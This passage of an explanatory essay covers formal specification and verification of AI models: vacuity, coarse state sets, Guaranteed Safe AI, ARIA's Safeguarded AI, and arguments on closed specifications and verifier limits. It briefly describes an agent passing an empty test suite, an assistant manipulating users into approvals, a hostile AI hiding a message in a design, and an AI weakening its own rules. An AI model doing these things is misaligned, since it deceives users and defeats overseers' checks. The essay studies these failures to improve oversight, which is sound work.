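A defender of trace properties can reply that these limits depend on what the states contain. If each state includes a second copy of the system, a comparison of two runs becomes a trace property. If each state records whether a stop is still reachable, the requirement about stopping becomes an invariant. Clarkson and Schneider also show how to store transition probabilities in the states, which lets hyperproperties express probabilistic requirements.

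Each of these additions makes checking harder. A second copy squares the number of possible states, and k copies raise it to the power k. A deployed assistant's log also contains only one copy, so someone would have to run the other for the monitor. Finkbeiner mentions a security technique that does run several copies of a program with different secret inputs. This is harder for an agent that deals with people and websites, because we can copy the agent but not the user who answers it.

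A state can record that "the user can still stop the assistant", but an observer of one run cannot establish whether this is true. Someone has to work it out from a model of the assistant, so the trace only repeats the result of that analysis and provides no independent evidence for it.

We could even store the assistant's complete program in every state. Any requirement on programs would then be a trace property, because P could contain exactly the traces whose first state holds an acceptable program. The test with three agents would no longer apply, since different programs would never share a trace. But we would have to analyse the program to decide whether a trace is in P, and the rest of the trace would make no difference.

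## When a specification admits the wrong traces

A proof that T(A) ⊆ P establishes that all the assistant's traces are in P, but not that P is the set its author intended. P may be too large, too small, or defined over the wrong state space.

### Sets that are too large

An assistant that declines every request produces the trace r w r w…. This trace is in P_safe because the assistant never deletes anything, and it is in P_live because a w follows every r. The assistant therefore satisfies P, but it is useless to anyone who wants a file deleted.

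An obvious repair is to add the rule G(a → F d), which requires a deletion after every approval. This excludes r a w w w…, in which the assistant gets approval and then does nothing. But r w r w… still passes because it contains no a, so an assistant that never seeks approval never has to delete a file.

We cannot require an a after every r, because only the user can approve. We could add a state q, in which the assistant asks for approval, and require G(r → F q). The assistant would then have to ask, though it could ask in a message so confusing that the user never agrees.

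The rule G(a → F d) also excludes some reasonable behaviour. Suppose the user approves a deletion and then makes a new request before the assistant has acted. Under P_safe, the new request cancels the approval. The assistant must still delete something eventually, but may not do so without another approval. If the user never gives one, the assistant breaks one of the two rules whatever it does. The repaired specification therefore excludes the trace r a r w w w…, although it still admits r w r w….

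### Vacuous satisfaction

The trace r w r w… satisfies G(a → F d) only because the formula's "if" part, a, is never true. Verification researchers call this *vacuous* satisfaction. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant described the problem in 1994 as "antecedent failure", and most early work on detecting it used a definition by Beer and colleagues. Under that definition, a model satisfies a formula vacuously if we could replace some part of the formula with anything and the model would still satisfy the result.

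Only the replacement that is hardest to satisfy needs testing. For F d in G(a → F d), that replacement is "false", which turns the formula into G ¬a. If the model satisfies G ¬a, it satisfies the rule no matter what the rule requires after an approval. The table applies the test to two assistants, one that always declines and one that waits for approval and then deletes the file.

| Rule | Part replaced with "false" | Result | Always declines | Waits, then deletes |
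|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(r → F w) | F w | G ¬r | violates it | violates it |
| P_safe | a | G ¬d | satisfies it | violates it |
| G(a → F d) | F d | G ¬a | satisfies it | violates it |

The assistant that always declines satisfies the last two results, so it satisfies both original rules vacuously. For the other assistant, a model checker would return a counterexample to G ¬a, such as w r a d w w w…. This is an *interesting witness*, a trace on which the original rule holds and the part in question matters. An engineer can read it to see whether the rule works as intended.

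*LASA* (2025), a hardware security paper, restates the main complexity results. Checking a formula for vacuity takes at most about the time of ordinary model checking multiplied by the formula's length. For LTL, deciding whether an interesting witness exists is PSPACE-complete.

A vacuity warning does not always indicate a fault. Replacing r with "true" in G(r → F w) gives G F w. Any assistant that keeps returning to w satisfies this, so a checker would report that r makes no difference even if the assistant is good. A rule can also pass the check when the assistant is nearly useless. For example, an assistant that seeks approval for one request and declines all others still produces a witness for G(a → F d).

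The same idea works for recorded runs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) takes each "if" part of a formula, writes a second formula stating that this part never happens, and classifies a run as vacuous if it satisfies the second formula. If 1,000 sessions of the file assistant all satisfy G(a → F d) but only three contain an approval, only those three are evidence that the assistant carries out approved deletions.

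According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, but the software that runs language-model agents has nothing equivalent. This software often uses a command or a test suite to decide whether an agent's work is acceptable. If the rule is "all tests pass" and the test folder is empty, a coding agent passes without writing any working code.

### Sets that are too small

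Suppose a company's legal department adds the rule "never delete anything", and its privacy officer adds "delete the old customer list at some point". In the four-state version, these rules are G ¬d and F d. No trace satisfies both, so the specification is now the empty set. A satisfiability test would find the contradiction. Trying to verify an assistant would also reveal it, because any assistant with at least one trace would fail.

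The contradiction is easier to miss if a learning algorithm uses the specification. J is then 0 for every policy, so every policy is optimal, including one that deletes the whole disk. Similarly, if the assumption E in a specification E → G is contradictory, no trace meets E, so every trace satisfies E → G.

A set can also exclude everything the user wants without being empty. With only the legal department's rule, P still contains w w w… and r w r w…, so it passes the satisfiability test, but no deletion is ever acceptable. To find this error, we need examples of traces that should be in the set, such as r a d w w w….

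A tool can help produce such examples by taking two candidate formulas, φ and ψ, and searching for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ. If φ is P without the rule G(a → F d) and ψ is P with it, the tool might return r a w w w…, and the user can decide whether that behaviour is acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI systems could generate cases of this kind and criticise proposed specifications.

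### State sets that are too coarse

Suppose the user approves the deletion of an old draft, and the assistant deletes a tax return instead. The four-state trace is r a d w w w…, the same as if the assistant had deleted the draft. Every specification over S therefore accepts both histories or rejects both. Barke and Murali likewise observe that two agents satisfy the same properties if they are indistinguishable in the vocabulary of logged events.

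In general, let D be a more detailed state set, and let h be the function that maps each detailed state to a state in S. A set Q of detailed traces can be expressed over S exactly when, for any two traces that h maps to the same sequence, Q contains both or neither. Otherwise, we have to approximate Q. A lenient approximation accepts a sequence over S if at least one of the corresponding detailed traces is in Q, while a strict one accepts it only if all of them are. If the user has at least two files, any sequence with a d could be one in which the assistant deleted the wrong file, so the strict approximation forbids all deletions.

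The alternative is to refine S. We can replace a and d with separate states a_f and d_f for each file f, which gives 2 + 2n states for n files, or 2,002 for 1,000 files. P_safe then becomes one rule per file:

(¬d_f W a_f) ∧ G(r → (¬d_f W a_f)).

A single deterministic automaton for all the rules would have to record which files have a valid approval, which takes 2ⁿ + 1 modes for n files. Checking each file's rule separately with a three-mode automaton takes much less computation. The new rules are stricter than the old P_safe, so an assistant that passed before has to be verified again. Its log also now has to include the file name in every approval and deletion.

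Even the refined states may be too coarse. If the user approves deleting report.doc and another program then saves a different document under that name, the assistant can delete the new document, which the user has never seen, without violating the rule. We could record the contents of files as well as their names, but the state set would be vastly larger. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same trade-off for models of the world in general. A more abstract set of states can make specifications easier to write and verify, but may make the model's predictions less accurate.

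### Things the state set has no name for

Suppose an update allows the assistant to move files to an archive that erases them after 30 days. None of the four states was meant to cover archiving. If nobody changes the labelling function, it may label the archiving step w, because the file has not yet been erased. The assistant could then archive files without approval and still satisfy P.

We could add a fifth state, o, for anything other than the original four. The traces P then permits depend on how we wrote it down. As a set of sequences over w, r, a and d, P contains no trace with an o, so every archiving step is a violation. But o does not appear in the formulas for P_safe and P_live, so if we read them over the five states, they allow o anywhere. The two descriptions agreed on every trace over the original states, but whoever adds the new state has to choose between them.

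Treating every o as a violation is more cautious, and follows Barke and Murali's suggestion for incomplete logs. But it blocks harmless new abilities until somebody classifies them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

For a file assistant, people can correct most of these errors as they find them. Researchers disagree about whether formal specifications can also work for much more capable AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the model. They use "safety" for the most important requirements on an AI system's behaviour, whether or not these are safety properties in the technical sense. Their specifications can include probabilistic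 requirements and hyperproperties as well as trace properties.

They rank ways of obtaining a specification from level 0, having none, to level 7, encoding everything humans might want in every context. P_safe is at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. They recognise that broader concepts such as harm are hard to formalise. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may also stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective and face the same difficulty. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers to train AI with rewards, but it does not make harm easier to specify.

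A guarantee also depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to satisfy an n-step specification will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps and 0.37 for 10,000. They suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against all of them, much as the strategy definition lets the user do anything.

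Dalrymple led ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has £59 million to develop one version of this approach. (ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.) The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme has since changed direction:

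- In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the end of a planned machine-learning phase. Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway.
- Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published in May 2026 after succeeding Dalrymple as director, reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.
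- The first applications will be in cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a second call for projects on physical systems, though existing ones continue. The programme ends in late 2027.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said he still thought it technically possible to get everyone to use AI through such methods, but no longer politically feasible. Most of the programme's work on world models was still theoretical, with nothing yet for outsiders to try, and he expected useful tools at the end of 2027.

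Ammann also points out that as AI does more of the proving, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof that the assistant satisfies P, however clever the AI that wrote it, but it cannot detect that P permits r w r w…. The programme therefore also funds research on helping people audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

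### The argument from closure

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed encoding of human values is enough to keep increasingly autonomous AI aligned with them. The argument combines three problems:

- Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty, justice and mercy have no common scale on which we could always rank them.
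- An AI system changes the world it operates in, so the concepts in its specification stop fitting.

Spizzirri claims that known solutions to each problem fail because of the other problems, as long as the specification is *closed*, meaning that it no longer changes in response to the process it governs.

The first two problems matter mainly if a specification is supposed to capture human values as a whole. P_safe is a rule about deletions that somebody adopts, and writing it does not require inferring values from people's choices or ranking liberty against mercy. Others may disagree with the rule, for example if they think an assistant should remove illegal material without its owner's approval, but a proof that the assistant satisfies P_safe does not depend on who is right.

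The third problem applies to any trace property with fixed labels. In one of Spizzirri's examples, developers train an assistant to obtain consent, by which they mean explicit approval. The assistant later builds such rapport with users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The file assistant could cause a similar problem if it learned that users approve any list of more than fifty files without reading it. Every trace can stay in P even though the label *a* no longer has its original meaning.

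Spizzirri cites Alur and colleagues' results on learning as a formal version of part of this problem. But in those results the labels and the specification keep their meaning, and only the estimated transition probabilities are slightly wrong. The results therefore give reason to doubt learned policies, but they are not evidence that specifications become outdated.

Spizzirri accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited, task-specific systems with outside monitoring, which would include the file assistant. For autonomous systems, Spizzirri proposes an *open* specification, which changes continuously as the system interacts with people. Regular updates would not be enough, because the specification stays fixed between them.

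An open specification would make proofs less useful. If P changes to P′, a proof that T(A) ⊆ P still applies when P ⊆ P′, but otherwise we may have to start again. An assistant that helps to revise its own specification might also weaken the rule about approvals. Spizzirri acknowledges the risk of manipulation and does not settle whether an open specification is achievable. It seems safer for people to revise S and P whenever the file assistant gains a new ability.

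### The argument from complexity and learning theory

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, treats an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs and considers three requirements for a verifier. It should never certify a misaligned system (*soundness*), never reject an aligned one (*completeness*), and finish in polynomial time (*tractability*). Agarwal gives two separate arguments that no verifier can meet all three if alignment means correct behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs.

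The first concerns computation. Deciding whether a neural network of a common type satisfies even a simple linear property is NP-complete. Rice's theorem gives a stronger result for systems that can carry out any computation: no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of their input–output behaviour. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because their context and numerical precision are limited, so the NP-completeness result is the relevant one for them.

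This argument applies equally to "never issue an unapproved delete command", because it does not depend on what alignment means. But it concerns verifiers that must give the right answer for every system in a broad class, whereas a developer needs to verify only one system and can design it to make the proof easy. For example, a small program that blocks unapproved deletions lets us prove P_safe without analysing the network, as described earlier. A verifier that accepts only assistants with such a program is sound and fast but incomplete, because it rejects careful assistants that lack the program, although their developers can add it.

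Agarwal's other argument is statistical. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may give the same outputs on all of them but differ elsewhere. In the paper's example, a system receives a number x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input in that range cannot distinguish them.

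This argument assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by testing it. A verifier that can read θ just has to compare it with 0.05, and Agarwal's definition of a verifier does not exclude this. Agarwal's own experiment uses *interval bound propagation*, which uses a network's weights to calculate limits on its output for a whole box of inputs at once. On a small network, it certified boxes covering up to 49% of the target region and was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Each certified box contains infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of tests could cover. The statistical argument therefore applies only to testing, not to proofs based on a system's code or weights.

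Agarwal agrees that partial guarantees are possible and recommends listing, with every safety claim, the inputs it covers, the specification it uses and what it leaves out.

### Proving narrow properties

Neither argument rules out proving limited trace properties, some of which are valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers have already verified substantial systems. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry people. She adds that the effort of proving has scaled poorly with system size, a problem she hopes AI can solve.

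Barke and Murali, who approach agents from programming-language research, also favour limited rules. They concentrate on familiar software failures such as leaked secrets and missing permissions. They expect formal specifications to cover some social harms, such as privacy violations, but not others, such as graphic images, because what counts as graphic depends on the culture. They consider permissions and resource use the most interesting immediate problem. When choosing a logic, they care more about which algorithms are available to check it than about how much it can express.

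Another way to avoid a general definition of safety is to specify a whole system instead of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, citing work by Seshia and others. Correct object recognition is hard to define for every possible image, but a rule for the whole car can be about collisions, regardless of how the car recognises objects.

Narrow proofs can be combined. If T(A) ⊆ P₁ and T(A) ⊆ P₂, then T(A) ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂. But the intersection may still contain unwanted traces. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple, doubted that many small guarantees would add up to the protection people need from advanced AI. Dalrymple's answer for physical systems was to verify that a factory can make only one kind of product. We could trust a factory that makes protective masks if we proved that it cannot make drones or anything else, without having to define harm.

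Dalrymple also described how to use an AI system that might be hostile. If a specification for a mask sets only limits on cost, weight and efficiency, many designs satisfy it, and the AI could choose one with a hidden message engraved on it. He would therefore add perhaps fifty ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible surface, so that only one design is best, and require the AI to prove that its answer is that design. The AI can then choose only whether to answer. This works only if people can reliably audit the specification. Dalrymple personally estimates that tasks that could be specified this tightly account for 5 to 12% of GDP.
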